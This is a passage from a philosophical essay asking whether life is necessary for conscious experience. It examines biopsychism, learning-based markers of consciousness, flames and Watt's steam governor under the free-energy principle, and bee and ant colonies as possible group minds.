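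Godfrey-Smith answers that later brains may have transformed experience without creating it. Sudden pain, thirst and breathlessness can interrupt organised thought, and they don't seem to require an internal model of the world. They may be much older than human vision. This view is plausible, but it makes explaining why feeling should have begun with animals harder. If the oldest feelings register that something is wrong with the body's chemistry, we need a reason to deny them to a bacterium, which also detects and responds to such trouble.

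### The case for feeling in every cell

Biopsychism follows quite easily from two premises that Godfrey-Smith takes seriously. The first is a simple form of functionalism, on which feeling is what cognition is like from the inside. The second is that bacteria have a minimal form of cognition. If both are true, bacteria also have a minimal form of feeling. Unlike panpsychism, the view that all matter has a mental side, biopsychism does not extend experience to rocks. Godfrey-Smith neither adopts biopsychism nor dismisses it entirely.

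In *The CBC theory and its entailments*, Reber, Miller and colleagues (2023) make the much bolder claim that all living things, and only living things, are conscious, including bacteria and archaea, another ancient group of single-celled organisms. They argue that these cells learn, remember, make decisions and cooperate, and that so many abilities are unlikely to have each evolved separately as unfeeling mechanisms. They also argue that anyone who thinks consciousness began later, with birds for example, must explain how feeling arose in them when the species they evolved from had none. They call this the "emergentist's dilemma".

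Reber and colleagues concede that they also face a version of this dilemma, since they must explain how the first cells came to feel. Moving the start of experience back to the start of life replaces one unexplained transition with another. The argument about separate mechanisms also shows little, because abilities can share chemical machinery and evolve together without anything being felt.

Robinson, Mallatt and colleagues (2024), in *Cell consciousness*, also dispute the biological evidence. They find no convincing case of a bacterium or archaeon learning by association, that is, learning within its own lifetime that one thing goes with another. Some bacteria prepare for one change when they detect another, but natural selection built that connection into their genes over many generations. They add that chemotaxis consists of a few molecular reactions that fairly simple equations describe,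 which leaves no room for consciousness.

A complete chemical description of a bacterium doesn't rule out feeling. If it did, a complete description of the human brain would rule out feeling in us. But we can explain what the bacterium does through chemistry, without mentioning feeling, so its behaviour gives us no particular reason to believe that it feels.

Some cells also stop responding when exposed to anaesthetics, including paramecia, which are single-celled organisms much larger than bacteria. Supporters of cell consciousness have suggested that the drugs act on feeling in these cells as they do in us. But anaesthetics affect ion channels and other structures found in many kinds of cell, so they can stop a paramecium from responding even if it feels nothing.

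### From mattering to feeling

Thompson's *Could All Life Be Sentient?* (2022) is the most careful attempt to derive feeling from life. Thompson uses "sentience" in the narrower sense of a capacity for pleasant, unpleasant or perhaps neutral feelings. The paper starts from autopoiesis but adds a second requirement, adaptivity. A living system must be able to register whether it is nearing the limits beyond which it would fall apart, and act accordingly. Without this requirement, a membrane that only renewed itself, with no chemistry inside, might count as alive.

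A system with both properties treats some conditions as good for it and others as bad. Thompson calls this "sense-making", and a bacterium swimming towards food is the simplest known example. The argument for biopsychism also needs the premise that treating things as good or bad involves feeling attracted or repelled by them. If that is true, every living thing is sentient.

Thompson does not find a good enough reason to accept this premise. We can suppose without contradiction that a cell responds to what is good for it but feels nothing pleasant, and we don't need feeling to explain the response. The premise may also count too many things as sentient. The immune system and insect colonies may be self-maintaining in the relevant way too, and we do not usually think of them as sentient individuals.

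Meincke thinks this gets the order backwards. Following the philosopher Hans Jonas, she argues that an organism must keep replacing its own matter to survive, so it needs things from the world, and that nothing can have needs unless it feels something. On her view, a bacterium that was indifferent to whether it found food would have no reason to make an effort to reach it, and nothing can have goals of its own without some feeling, however faint.

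Jablonka and Ginsburg reply that this simply makes feeling part of the definition of life. Their reply seems right, since a tomato plant needs water in the ordinary sense that it will die without any, whether or not it feels thirsty. Meincke can use "need" in a stronger sense that implies feeling, but then someone has to show that a bacterium has needs of that kind.

Thompson takes another argument from Jonas that does not depend on explaining bacterial behaviour. He argues that physics and chemistry alone would not let us recognise anything as alive, because they describe only matter in motion. We recognise living things because we are alive ourselves and know what that feels like, so he thinks we are entitled to attribute some feeling of being alive to all living things. But even if we could recognise life only by drawing on our own feelings, the things we recognise as alive need not have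 such feelings. Thompson acknowledges that the argument does not answer scientific questions such as whether bacteria find anything pleasant.

Biopsychists also have to explain how animals can be unconscious. Jablonka and Ginsburg ask how an animal whose cells all feel could lose consciousness under an anaesthetic. The psychologist Arthur Reber and the biologist František Baluška have proposed that each cell keeps its own feelings while contributing to those of the whole body. If so, a patient's cells might go on feeling during an operation while the patient felt nothing. This is consistent, but it means that whether the patient feels pain depends on how the cells work together, since they are alive in either case. Even if biopsychism is true, life alone does not explain the experiences that people can report.

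### Is the case for animals any better?

Thompson once favoured restricting sentience to animals with nervous systems, but no longer finds the reasons compelling. One proposed reason is that neurons are electrically excitable, but so are paramecia, amoebae, plant cells and swimming bacteria. Large networks of neurons produce electrical patterns that change with waking and sleep, but we cannot tell from this whether every kind of feeling requires such patterns or only the kind animals have.

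Ginsburg and Jablonka give another reason to doubt that bacteria feel. People and animals can evaluate stimuli and coordinate their movements unconsciously, so bacteria might do the same. Thompson answers that a person who adjusts their posture without noticing is still a conscious being, and that what happens in one part of such a being is a poor guide to the whole life of a bacterium. This weakens the comparison but isn't evidence that bacteria feel. The comparison still shows that a useful response need not come with a feeling of its own.

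In a later book, *Metazoa* (2020), Godfrey-Smith rejected biopsychism partly because what bacteria do did not seem to him to involve feeling. Thompson readily sees feeling in microbes, and remembers the biologist Lynn Margulis showing films of them and arguing that they were sentient. Both impressions are weak evidence. Thompson concludes that neither the case for biopsychism nor the case for restricting sentience to animals is conclusive, because any theory that might decide between the two views faces the validation problem that Bayne and colleagues found with tests for consciousness.

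The two views need not be equally likely. Robinson and colleagues point out that injury to particular brain regions can profoundly alter or abolish consciousness, and that electrically stimulating such regions can produce sensations. This is strong evidence that our own experiences depend on organised activity in a brain. A biopsychist can object that we would have found the same thing even if bacteria felt something, since only people can tell us about their sensations. But nothing in a bacterium's behaviour requires us to suppose that it has feelings.

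### Learning as a sign of experience

Ginsburg and Jablonka accept that experience, as we know it, grew out of life, and that all living things are cognitive in a broad sense. Amoebae, for instance, can learn to respond more or less strongly to a repeated stimulus. But they place the beginning of experience much later than the first cells. In *Unlimited Associative Learning and the origins of consciousness* (2020), they and the philosopher Jonathan Birch look for a single ability that an animal could have only if it also had everything consciousness is likely to require.

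Their candidate is unlimited associative learning. Suppose a young bird eats a wasp and is stung. It can learn to avoid the wasp's combination of stripes, buzzing and smell, even though the combination was new to it and some time passed between the sight of the wasp and the pain. It may then come to avoid a bush where it often sees wasps, even if it has never been stung there, and it can quickly change its behaviour if the insects turn out to be harmless. An animal that can do all this can keep building chains of associations for the rest of its life.

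Birch and colleagues argue that such learning depends on eight capacities: an animal must make information widely available within its brain, combine features into objects, attend selectively, represent the world and its body, connect events over time, evaluate them, act with a body, and distinguish itself from other things. They think most researchers would agree that a living animal with all eight is conscious. Most vertebrates probably have this kind of learning, as do octopuses, squid, cuttlefish and some arthropods, including honeybees and fruit flies. Which animals have it remains a conjecture because researchers have usually tested its component abilities separately.

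Researchers can test the proposal in people. It predicts that someone shown an image too briefly to see it consciously may still learn a simple association with it, but will not be able to learn in the more advanced ways. Clear evidence that people can learn in those ways without seeing the image consciously would count heavily against the marker. If the prediction held, it would show that advanced learning and experience go together in humans, but it would not establish that they do in bees.

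The most serious objection concerns the list of eight capacities. Thompson points out that researchers may agree that these capacities accompany consciousness but not that they are enough for it. Some theorists think a conscious being must also represent its own mental states, so they would not accept that a bee with all eight capacities must feel anything.

Even if the list is right, it cannot show that bacteria feel nothing. Birch and colleagues treat the learning ability as a sign of consciousness, but in *The learning-consciousness connection* they decline to treat its absence as a sign that consciousness is missing. This is sensible, since damage to the hippocampus can impair some of this learning in people who are plainly still conscious. Ginsburg and Jablonka's case against feeling in bacteria therefore has to rest on their other arguments, chiefly that nothing a cell does requires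 feeling.

### Could the extra ingredient work alone?

If bacteria feel nothing, then metabolism, self-maintenance and reproduction together are not sufficient for experience. Godfrey-Smith adds richer sensing and action, and Ginsburg and Jablonka add the organisation that supports advanced learning. Neither addition is described in terms of metabolism, which raises the question of whether a nonliving thing that had one of them would have experiences.

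Godfrey-Smith answers that a nonliving thing would not have quite the same ingredient. A robot might really perceive and learn, in a broad sense of those words, but the details would differ. The philosopher David Chalmers imagines replacing someone's neurons one by one with silicon devices that do the same job, and argues that the person's experience would stay the same. Godfrey-Smith replies that the devices could not do exactly that job, because neurons change slightly whenever they are active, while engineers design computer parts to change as little as possible through use. As more neurons were replaced, the person would work differently inside and begin to behave differently.

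This is a reasonable objection to Chalmers's example, but it does not show that experience requires metabolism. Godfrey-Smith claims only that there is no reason to expect such a machine to have experiences like ours, which leaves open whether it would have experiences of another kind. It is also unclear which differences matter. Engineers could make artificial neurons that change with use without needing to metabolise. Anyone who thinks metabolism is required would have to identify something that only a metabolising system can do and explain why feeling depends on it.

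Birch and colleagues leave the question open in a different way. They claim that the eight capacities are sufficient for consciousness in living organisms under the actual laws of nature. They accept that people might build a machine that was capable of unlimited associative learning but lacked most of the eight capacities. They don't count such a machine as a counterexample, because it would owe its ability to living designers. Unlimited associative learning can therefore still serve as a marker for tracing how consciousness evolved, but their argument doesn't settle whether a machine with all eight capacities would be conscious.

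Of the eight, evaluation is the most clearly connected to metabolism. Some things are good or bad for a bee or a bacterium because they help or threaten its survival. If an evaluation can be felt only when the evaluator's own existence is at stake, the extra ingredient requires some form of self-maintenance. It does not if a system only has to rank outcomes and act on the ranking. Comparing bacteria with bees cannot settle which is true, because both are alive.

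## Flames and steam engines

Flames, storms and engines are not alive, but each does something that living things do. Flames spread, hurricanes keep their shape for days while air streams through them, and engines turn fuel into movement. Almost nobody thinks any of them feels anything, so they are good tests of whether these abilities are sufficient for experience.

### Flames, storms and robot tortoises

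A candle flame keeps itself going. Its heat melts the wax, the wick draws up the liquid, and the heat turns it into a vapour that burns. The burning also produces very reactive fragments of molecules, which help sustain the burning. Gas passes through the flame in a fraction of a second, so the flame, like an organism, keeps its form while its matter changes. A flame can also reproduce, in a sense, by lighting a second candle. But the second flame depends on its own wick and wax and inherits nothing from the first, so flames don't evolve by natural selection.

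A hurricane draws its energy from warm seawater. Moist air rises near the centre, and its vapour condenses into cloud and rain, which releases heat. The heated air keeps rising, the pressure below it falls, and more moist air flows in over the sea. Over land the storm loses its supply of moisture and soon weakens.

Boden's discussion of volcanoes is a good guide to both flames and steam engines. An active volcano would not exist without huge amounts of energy, but she thinks it uses, collects, stores or spends energy only in a weakly metaphorical sense, and certainly doesn't budget it. The table applies her three senses of metabolism to a flame, a hurricane, a car engine and one of Grey Walter's tortoises.

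| | Weak: needs energy to exist | Middle: has its own store of energy to power its behaviour | Strong: builds and maintains its own body |
|---|---|---|---|
| Candle flame | Yes | No | No |
| Hurricane | Yes | No | No |
| Car engine | Only while running; the metal lasts without fuel | Arguably, if the fuel tank counts as part of it | No |
| Robot tortoise | Only while active; the body lasts without power | Yes | No |

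The weak sense fits the flame and the hurricane better than the machines, because a flame stops existing when its fuel runs out and a car does not. For the middle sense, Boden allows a system to be assigned its energy instead of collecting it, so a car that someone else has fuelled seems to qualify. One could object that the car's movements are really the driver's behaviour.

Nothing in the table metabolises in the strong sense. A cell breaks some molecules down for energy and uses the energy to build others, whereas a flame only breaks its fuel down. Spontaneous order is not enough for life either. In Boden's example, the Belousov-Zhabotinsky reaction, two liquids form visible whorls and circles when mixed.

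Grey Walter's tortoises come closest to behaving like animals. Each had a light sensor, a touch sensor, two motors and two vacuum tubes. With a charged battery, a tortoise approached moderate light and turned away from bright light. As the battery ran down, bright light stopped repelling it, so it ended up in a hutch that contained a bright lamp and a charger. Each tortoise also carried a small lamp, which went out when the sensor picked up a light. In front of a mirror, the sensor picked up the lamp's reflection, so the lamp went out, the reflection vanished, and the lamp came on again. The tortoise flickered and jigged, and Grey Walter remarked that if an animal did this, people might accept it as evidence of some self-awareness.

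We know the tortoises' circuit, though, and it explains their dance without any awareness. If the tortoises felt nothing, as nearly everyone would agree, then storing energy and using it to find more is not sufficient for experience. Boden notes that such robots would count as alive if the middle sense of metabolism were the criterion for life, which is a reason to doubt that criterion.

### Energy use and experience

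An adult who eats 2,000 kilocalories a day uses energy at an average rate of about 97 watts. The brain uses about a fifth of this, or roughly 20 watts. A small petrol engine burns about 0.8 litres an hour while idling. Since a litre of petrol releases about 32 megajoules, the idling engine uses about 7,000 watts, roughly 350 times as much as the brain. A candle that burns six grams of wax an hour releases about 70 watts, and a hurricane releases several hundred trillion watts.

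Power use is a poor guide to consciousness even when adjusted for weight. A 1.4-kilogram brain uses about 14 watts per kilogram, while an idling 130-kilogram engine uses about 54. A cyclist's power use may rise tenfold on a steep hill, but nobody supposes that the cyclist becomes ten times as conscious. The treated pig brains at Yale used oxygen at close to normal rates but showed no sign of awareness.

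Someone who thinks that metabolism matters to experience could reply that experience depends on how a system uses its energy. A brain uses its energy to send signals and keep its cells in order, while an idling engine turns nearly all of its energy into waste heat. This reply seems right, but it concedes that depending on energy is not enough. A more promising idea is that experience comes from using energy to regulate oneself, but engineers had built self-regulating engines by the end of the eighteenth century.

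### Watt's governor

Steam engines powered machinery that worked best at a steady speed, but an engine's speed changed with its steam supply and load. In 1788 James Watt fitted a steam engine with a governor to regulate its speed. The governor has two metal balls on hinged arms, which hang from an upright spindle that the engine turns. When the engine speeds up, the balls swing outwards and upwards, and a linkage from the arms partly closes the steam valve, which slows the engine. When the engine slows too much, the balls drop and the valve opens again.

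Baltieri, Buckley and Bruineberg (2020), in *Predictions in the eye of the beholder*, give the standard equation for how the arms move. If θ is the angle between an arm and the spindle, and ω is the rate at which the arms rotate around the spindle, then

d²θ/dt² = ω² sin θ cos θ − (g/l) sin θ − (b/m) dθ/dt

Here *g* is the acceleration due to gravity, *l* the length of an arm, *m* the mass of a ball and *b* a friction constant. The rotation throws the arms outwards, gravity pulls them back down, and friction slows their movement up and down.

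When the arms settle at a fixed angle, dθ/dt and d²θ/dt² are both zero. If the arms are not hanging straight down, we can divide what remains by sin θ, which leaves

cos θ = g/(lω²)

Suppose the arms are half a metre long. At 5 radians a second (about 48 turns a minute), cos θ is 9.81/(0.5 × 25), or about 0.78, so the arms settle at about 38 degrees. At 6 radians a second, cos θ is about 0.55 and the angle is about 57 degrees. Increasing the speed by a fifth lifts the arms by 19 degrees, which is enough to move a valve a long way. Below about 4.4 radians a second the arms hang straight down, and the formula no longer applies because it would give a cosine greater than one.

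The governor keeps the speed only roughly constant. In the same model, steam drives the engine with a turning force *k* cos θ, where *k* is a constant, and the load resists with a force *G*. At a steady speed the two forces are equal, so a heavier load needs a larger cos θ, which means lower arms and slower rotation. With our half-metre arms, a load 44 percent heavier would slow the rotation from 6 radians a second to 5. An engine with no governor would slow down much more, or stop.

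A steam engine with a governor needs fuel to run and corrects its own speed, but hardly anyone thinks it has experiences. If it has none, then weak metabolism and regulation aren't sufficient for experience, even together, though both could still be necessary.

Panpsychists would not accept that the engine feels nothing, and Chalmers has taken seriously the idea that even a thermostat might have very simple experiences. *Diverse Intelligence*, a commentary on Seth's article, argues that very minimal systems have unexpected abilities, and that this makes it unlikely anyone can set convincing limits on what consciousness could be made of. This is a reason for some caution about engines, but an unexpected ability is weak evidence of feeling when we can fully explain the ability. The governor's equations explain all of its behaviour, and people can build or repair one without supposing that it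 feels anything.

### The governor as a predictor

The governor poses a more specific problem for theories that connect experience with the free-energy principle. The neuroscientist Karl Friston developed this principle, which starts from the fact that living things have to stay within a narrow range of states to survive. A fish has to stay in water, and a person's body temperature has to stay near 37°C. The principle describes such systems as if they had a model of what their senses should register and acted to avoid surprise. "Surprise" here measures how improbable a sensory state is according to the model, and need not involve any feeling. A system may be unable to calculate surprise directly, so the theory uses variational free energy, which is never smaller than surprise, so keeping it low also keeps surprise low. With some simplifying assumptions, this amounts to reducing prediction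 errors, the differences between what the model predicts and what the senses register.

A system can reduce a prediction error by revising its prediction or by acting to make the prediction true. For example, a person who expects a warm room and finds it cold can revise the expectation or turn up the heating. Friston and others call a process that includes such action active inference.

Seth uses this framework to connect experience with life. In his view, the contents of conscious perception are the brain's best guesses about the causes of its sensory signals, and the brain arrives at them by reducing prediction errors. Some of these guesses are about the state of the body and serve mainly to control it. Seth thinks something similar happens in every cell, which must resist disorder to stay alive. Reducing free energy would then connect perception with both metabolism and the cell's production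 of itself.

Baltieri and colleagues show that one can describe a steam engine in the same way. They treat the governor as an agent that "observes" the angle of its arms and "expects" the angle to return to a particular value, θ₀. They assume that this expectation is very strong, so that the agent's estimate of the angle settles at θ₀ almost at once. The part of the free energy that still varies is then

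½π(θ − θ₀)²

where π represents how reliable the observation is. The agent can reduce this quantity only by acting. If the expected angle is 38 degrees and the arms are at 40, there is an error of two degrees, and the engine has to slow down to remove it. With suitable values for the constants, the equation for this "action" is identical to the ordinary equation for how the engine's speed changes near its steady state.

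Baltieri and colleagues make the two equations match by setting π equal to *k* divided by the flywheel's moment of inertia and choosing another constant for convenience. They don't conclude from this that the governor predicts anything. The expectation and the uncertainty belong to the scientist's description, and they think it would be a category mistake to look for either inside the governor. Similarly, two electrons repel each other with a force that depends on the distance between them, but it would be strange to say that an electron measures the distance and calculates the force. Baltieri and colleagues also point out that one could treat the engine as the agent and the governor as the environment it observes.

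This last point makes it hard to maintain that reducing free energy guarantees experience. Suppose it did, and suppose a description of this kind were enough to show that a system reduces free energy. Then the governor would have experiences, and on the alternative description, so would the engine it controls. No fact about the machine would make one description more correct than the other. A theory that ties experience to free energy therefore has to specify which systems really reduce it, or what else a system needs to have experiences.

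### Does this undermine Seth's argument?

Seth does not claim that everything that reduces free energy is conscious, so the engine is not a counterexample to his biological naturalism. But the free-energy principle is a large part of his explanation of why experience should depend on life. If the principle also applies to steam engines, it can't by itself explain what is special about living things.

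In one way, the governor is a harder case for Seth than a computer is. He distinguishes the brain from a digital computer by saying that prediction in living things is a continuous physical process that may depend on its material, and that algorithms only faintly resemble it. But the governor also works by a continuous physical process. It has no software, and arms of a different length would change how it regulates the engine.

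*Steam-engine naturalism*, a commentary on Seth's article, objects to his use of predictive processing, the free-energy principle and active inference to argue that only biological systems are conscious and that artificial consciousness is impossible. Seth's position is a little weaker than this suggests, because he allows that a machine might be conscious if it was also in some relevant sense alive, but the objection to his use of the free-energy principle doesn't depend on this.

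Seth might answer that in living things the free energy of the statistical model is closely tied to thermodynamic free energy, the energy a system has available to do work. He suggests that the minimisation in metabolism and the minimisation in perception are in some physical sense the same, though he acknowledges that people still debate what this means. He relies partly on Landauer's principle, which sets the minimum energy needed to erase one bit of information, about 3 × 10⁻²¹ joules at body temperature. But the principle applies to laptops as much as to neurons, so it doesn't show that only living things can process information in the way that matters for experience.

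A cell uses energy to make the molecules that regulate it, while burning coal in a steam engine makes neither the governor's arms nor the valve. Di Paolo, Thompson and Beer complain in *Laying down a forking path* that writers who try to combine autopoiesis with the free-energy principle tend to disregard how Maturana and Varela defined autopoiesis. A governed engine fails that definition because none of its processes produces its parts. Someone who ties experience to autopoiesis can therefore exclude engines easily, but would still have to explain why making one's own parts should matter to feeling.

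### Being a model and having one

Seth gave another reply in an earlier paper, *A continuity of Markov blanket interpretations under the Free Energy Principle* (Seth, Korbak and Tschantz, 2022), which distinguishes between being a model and having one. An observer can treat the governor as a model of the engine, because the angle of its arms varies with the engine's speed. But the governor does not have a model that it uses to draw conclusions. Seth and his co-authors think brains are better described as having models. Having a model, they suggest, may make it possible to imagine things and to think about what would happen if things were different, and may perhaps also mark the difference between conscious and unconscious perception.

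The same mathematics can describe systems that have models and systems that don't, so we need another way to tell them apart. Seth and colleagues propose that we are justified in saying a system has a model if doing so leads to testable predictions we would not otherwise have made. The governor does badly on this test, because we can already predict what its arms will do from its equation of motion, and talk of expectations adds nothing. Seth and colleagues also think that having a model is a matter of degree.

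In 1995 Tim van Gelder used the steam engine's governor to argue that a system can respond skilfully to its surroundings without representing them. A computer programmed to do the same job might repeatedly measure the flywheel's speed, compare it with the desired speed, measure the steam pressure, calculate a change to the valve and make it. The governor does none of this. William Bechtel replied that the angle of the governor's arms does represent the engine's speed, because the valve responds to the angle as a stand-in for the speed.

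Hutson (2021), in *Representation in Dynamical Systems*, agrees with Bechtel. He thinks we hesitate to call the angle a representation because the arms physically push the valve shut, whereas we expect a representation to supply information. But another device could have passed on the same information without pushing anything. Even if Bechtel and Hutson are right, the angle represents only the present speed. As Hutson notes, more flexible behaviour requires access to things that are not immediately available, such as what is likely to happen next. A governor can't compare what would happen under two different loads before either has been applied.

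Having a model is therefore a plausible way to distinguish brains from governors, but not living things from machines. A car's navigation system has a stored map, which it can use to compare a coastal route with one through the hills before the car takes either. Crediting it with a map lets us predict which way it will send us when a bridge is closed. The system seems to pass the test that Seth and colleagues propose, at least to some degree, yet few people think it feels anything. So having a model is probably not sufficient for experience, and Seth and colleagues never claim that it is.

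The distinction between having a model and being one also makes the link between cells and brains less clear. A bacterium has a short-term memory, but it is doubtful whether it has a model in the sense that a brain does. If it merely is one, as the governor is, then some of the simplest living things lack what seems to matter for perception. Kleiner's worry that many of the properties Seth relies on may not be unique to living things also applies here, since regulation is found in engines and models are found in navigation systems.

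### Life without the free-energy principle

A biological naturalist can also do without the free-energy principle. Godfrey-Smith (2025), in *Biological Naturalism Without the Primacy of Prediction*, welcomes Seth's defence of biological naturalism but thinks relying on an ambitious form of the principle is probably a mistake. Although he accepts that prediction may be important in animal perception, he rejects the idea that action exists to make an animal's sensations more predictable.

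A well-known objection to that idea is that an animal could avoid surprises by staying in a dark room. Seth answers that living things must let some things change so that others stay the same, and an animal that never left the room would starve. Godfrey-Smith replies with the example of a male funnel-web spider, which can live in its den for years without starving because it catches passing prey. To mate, it has to leave and face many dangers, because no female will come to it. Leaving makes its life less predictable and does nothing to keep its body in a steady state, but males that never leave have no offspring.

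Corals raise a different difficulty. Many release their eggs and sperm into the sea in response to cues from their surroundings, and fertilisation depends on other corals of the same species doing so at the same time. A coral never receives any signal of whether its timing was good, so better timing can't be a way of making its later sensations more predictable. One might say that natural selection responds to the result, because genes for good timing become more common. Godfrey-Smith objects that "prediction" would then be only a metaphor, and that the theory would no longer place any limits on what an individual animal does.

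These examples suggest that the description of life as error reduction fits a governor better than a spider, because a governor only corrects departures from a steady state, while animals often have to leave one. Godfrey-Smith can therefore reject Seth's explanation of why life matters to experience and still think that life matters to it. His own explanation has to come from how metabolism, sensing and action work together in animals, and the steam engine is not evidence against that kind of explanation.

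## Bee and ant colonies

A honeybee colony consists of tens of thousands of animals, but in some ways it behaves like a single animal. Some biologists think the resemblance is close enough to call the colony a superorganism. If everything alive had experiences and a colony were alive as a whole, the colony would have a group mind, with experiences of its own in addition to any its bees have.

Someone who thinks life is necessary but not sufficient for experience doesn't have to accept that a bee colony has experiences. But a colony is harder to dismiss than a flame or a steam engine, because it comes much closer to meeting the conditions of reproduction, metabolism and self-maintenance, and it makes choices that no single bee makes.

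### Reproduction, warmth and energy

A honeybee queen can lay over a thousand eggs a day, but most become workers, which enlarge the colony or replace workers that have died. The colony reproduces by swarming. In late spring the workers rear new queens, and the old queen flies off with more than half of the workers to found a second colony. A daughter takes over the old nest. Most ant colonies instead send out winged queens, which mate, shed their wings and try to raise a first brood of workers alone.

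New colonies inherit genes through their queens, so successful colonies can leave more descendants that resemble them. *Divergent evolution of colony‐level metabolic scaling in ants* (Pequeno and Glazier, 2025) compares queens to the cells in an animal's body that produce eggs or sperm, and workers to all the other cells. On this comparison, a colony can reproduce even if its workers are sterile, just as a person can reproduce even though skin cells don't produce eggs or sperm.

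Colonies also regulate their temperature. Honeybees keep the part of the nest that holds their young at about 34 to 36°C. When it is too cold, workers press themselves against the brood cells and shiver their flight muscles. When it is too hot, they fan their wings and spread droplets of water, which cool the nest as they evaporate. A bee resting alone soon cools to air temperature, so the steady warmth depends more on the colony than on the individual bee. Watt's governor showed that regulation alone is not enough for experience, but a colony, unlike the engine, produces its own regulators, because it rears the bees that shiver.

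Some colonies have something like an immune system, which the biologist Aryel Goes discusses in *As colônias de formigas são conscientes?* ("Are ant colonies conscious?"), a volume edited by Fonseca and Cichoski (2025). Ants that have met a disease before can change how they clean the nest and one another, which helps more of them survive the next outbreak. Goes compares this to vaccination and thinks the workers' shared experience of past infections could be the basis of a consciousness spread through the colony. But our immune systems also adapt to past infections without our feeling anything, so this is better evidence of self-maintenance than of experience.

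A honeybee colony metabolises in Boden's middle sense, because it has its own store of energy, the honey it lives on in winter. It arguably metabolises in the strong sense too, because it turns pollen and honey into wax for the comb and into new workers to replace the summer ones, which live for only a few weeks. The colony could metabolise even if all the chemistry happens inside the bees, just as a mule metabolises although most of its chemistry happens inside its cells. Autopoiesis is more doubtful, because Maturana and Varela require a system to produce its own boundary. Guard bees recognise strangers by smell and turn them away, but the wall of the nest is usually a hollow tree, and foragers may be several kilometres outside it.

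Biologists have also compared how much energy colonies and animals use. They describe the relation between metabolic rate *R* and body mass *M* with the equation

R = aMᵇ

where *a* and *b* are constants. If *b* is 1, an animal ten times as heavy uses ten times as much energy. In most animals *b* is lower, so large animals use less energy per gram than small ones. Chen Hou and colleagues (2010), in *Energetic basis of colonial living in social insects*, found that the energy use of whole colonies rose with roughly the three-quarter power of their mass, much as it does in single animals. With an exponent of 0.75, a colony ten times as heavy uses only about 5.6 times as much energy.

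This is surprising, because a colony grows by adding separate ants. A common explanation for the low exponent in animals is that a large body has less surface per gram for taking in what it needs. But as Pequeno and Glazier point out, ten ants have ten times the surface of one ant, so this explanation implies an exponent of 1 for a mere heap of ants. *An Integrated Perspective on the Causes of Hypometric Metabolic Scaling in Animals* (2022) adds that limits on oxygen or food are unlikely to explain the pattern in laboratory colonies, which usually have plenty of both. When experimenters changed the size of colonies, the colonies' metabolic rate changed too. Members of larger colonies are less active on average, but this accounts for only part of the difference.

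Pequeno and Glazier have since shown that no single exponent fits all colonies. In their data on 51 ant species, the exponent was 0.69 for mainly plant-feeding species and 0.81 for mainly predatory ones. It was 0.75 for species whose workers are all alike and 0.89 for those whose workers come in different sizes or shapes. Larger colonies do not fit into the measuring chambers, so most of those measured had no more than a few hundred ants, and the pattern in colonies of millions is less certain.

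*Reverse social contagion as a mechanism for regulating mass behaviors* (2024) proposes that active ants calm one another when they meet, and concludes that ants control their energy use at the level of the colony. If so, the colony is a real metabolic unit, not just a convenient category for biologists. But a tree is also a metabolic unit, so we cannot infer from this that a colony feels anything.

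### How a swarm chooses a home

The best evidence that colonies do something like thinking comes from honeybees looking for a new nest. After leaving the old one, a swarm of perhaps 10,000 bees hangs from a branch while a few hundred scouts inspect holes in trees. The choice matters because most new colonies die in their first winter, even after finding a home.

A scout that finds a suitable hole returns and performs a waggle dance on the surface of the swarm. The angle of the dance gives the direction of the site relative to the sun, and the length of each waggling run gives its distance. The better the site, the more times the scout repeats the dance. Other scouts follow the directions, inspect the site themselves, and may then dance for it too.

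The biologist Thomas Seeley found that scouts lose interest at a fairly steady rate, dancing about 15 fewer circuits after each trip. This magnifies differences in how much scouts dance for different sites. If a scout from an excellent site begins with 90 circuits and one from a mediocre site with 30, the first will dance 90, 75, 60, 45, 30 and 15 circuits, or 315 in total, and the second 30 and 15, or 45. The better site's advantage is three to one in the first dance and seven to one in total.

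The search ends when about 20 to 30 scouts are at one site at the same time. They return to the swarm and make a piping sound that prompts the other bees to warm their flight muscles, and the swarm takes off. Seeley and Susannah Buhrman (2001) offered five swarms a choice of one roomy nest box and four smaller but acceptable ones, and four swarms chose the roomy box. Most scouts visit only one site, so the swarm as a whole compares sites that most individual scouts do not compare.

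A swarm could get stuck choosing between two equally good sites. In 2012 Seeley and colleagues reported how bees avoid this. They gave swarms a choice between two identical boxes and marked the scouts at each box with a different colour of paint. Scouts from one box gave a short beep as they butted their heads against bees dancing for the other. A dancer that received enough of these "stop signals" stopped dancing.

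The team's mathematical model explains why this helps. Let A and B be the proportions of scouts that support each site and U the proportion that are undecided. Then

dA/dt = γU + ρAU − αA − σAB

Here γ is the rate at which undecided scouts discover the site by themselves, ρ the rate at which supporters recruit them, α the rate at which supporters lose interest, and σ the strength of the stop signals. If the sites are equally good, the equation for B has the same form, and subtracting it gives

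d(A − B)/dt = (ρU − α)(A − B)

One site's lead therefore grows only if ρU is greater than α, so enough scouts must be undecided. The stop signals drop out of this equation because they remove the same number of supporters from each site. But those supporters become undecided again, which raises U.

With ρ = 1, α = 0.25 and γ = 0.05, values chosen only for illustration, a lead grows if more than 25 percent of the scouts are undecided. Without stop signals, the swarm settles with 22 percent undecided, so any lead shrinks and the tie persists. With stop signals at σ = 1, an exact tie would leave 45 percent undecided, and the slightest lead would grow until one side dominated. In many models of decisions in the brain, groups of neurons that favour different options similarly inhibit one another until one group reaches a threshold.

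Reina, Bose and colleagues (2018), in *Psychophysical Laws and the Superorganism*, used a model of this kind to test whether a swarm would follow laws that psychologists discovered in people. One is Weber's law, which states that the smallest difference people can notice is a fixed proportion of the quantities being compared. Someone who can just tell 100 grams from 102 needs a difference of four grams at 200. In the model, the swarm's errors likewise depended on the difference in quality between two sites relative to their average quality.

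The modelled swarm also took longer when it had more sites to choose from, as the Hick-Hyman law predicts. In its simplest form, this law says that the time needed to choose among *n* equally likely options is

T = a + b log₂ n

so going from two options to four adds as much time as going from four to eight. And the swarm decided faster when the sites were better on average, in line with Piéron's law, on which people react faster to stronger stimuli.

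These results are predictions from a model, and nobody has yet confirmed all of them in real swarms. Even if they are right, they are weak evidence about whether swarms feel anything. Reina and colleagues note that Weber's law also holds for some single-celled organisms, and suggest that such laws come from basic features of how systems process information.

Still, the comparison of bacteria with bees left open whether an evaluation can be felt only if it involves risk to the evaluator's own existence, and swarms bear on that question. A swarm ranks its options, acts on the ranking, and is likely to die if it chooses badly. Anyone who thinks this combination is enough for experience has a reason to believe swarms have experience.

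### The Ant Colony Test

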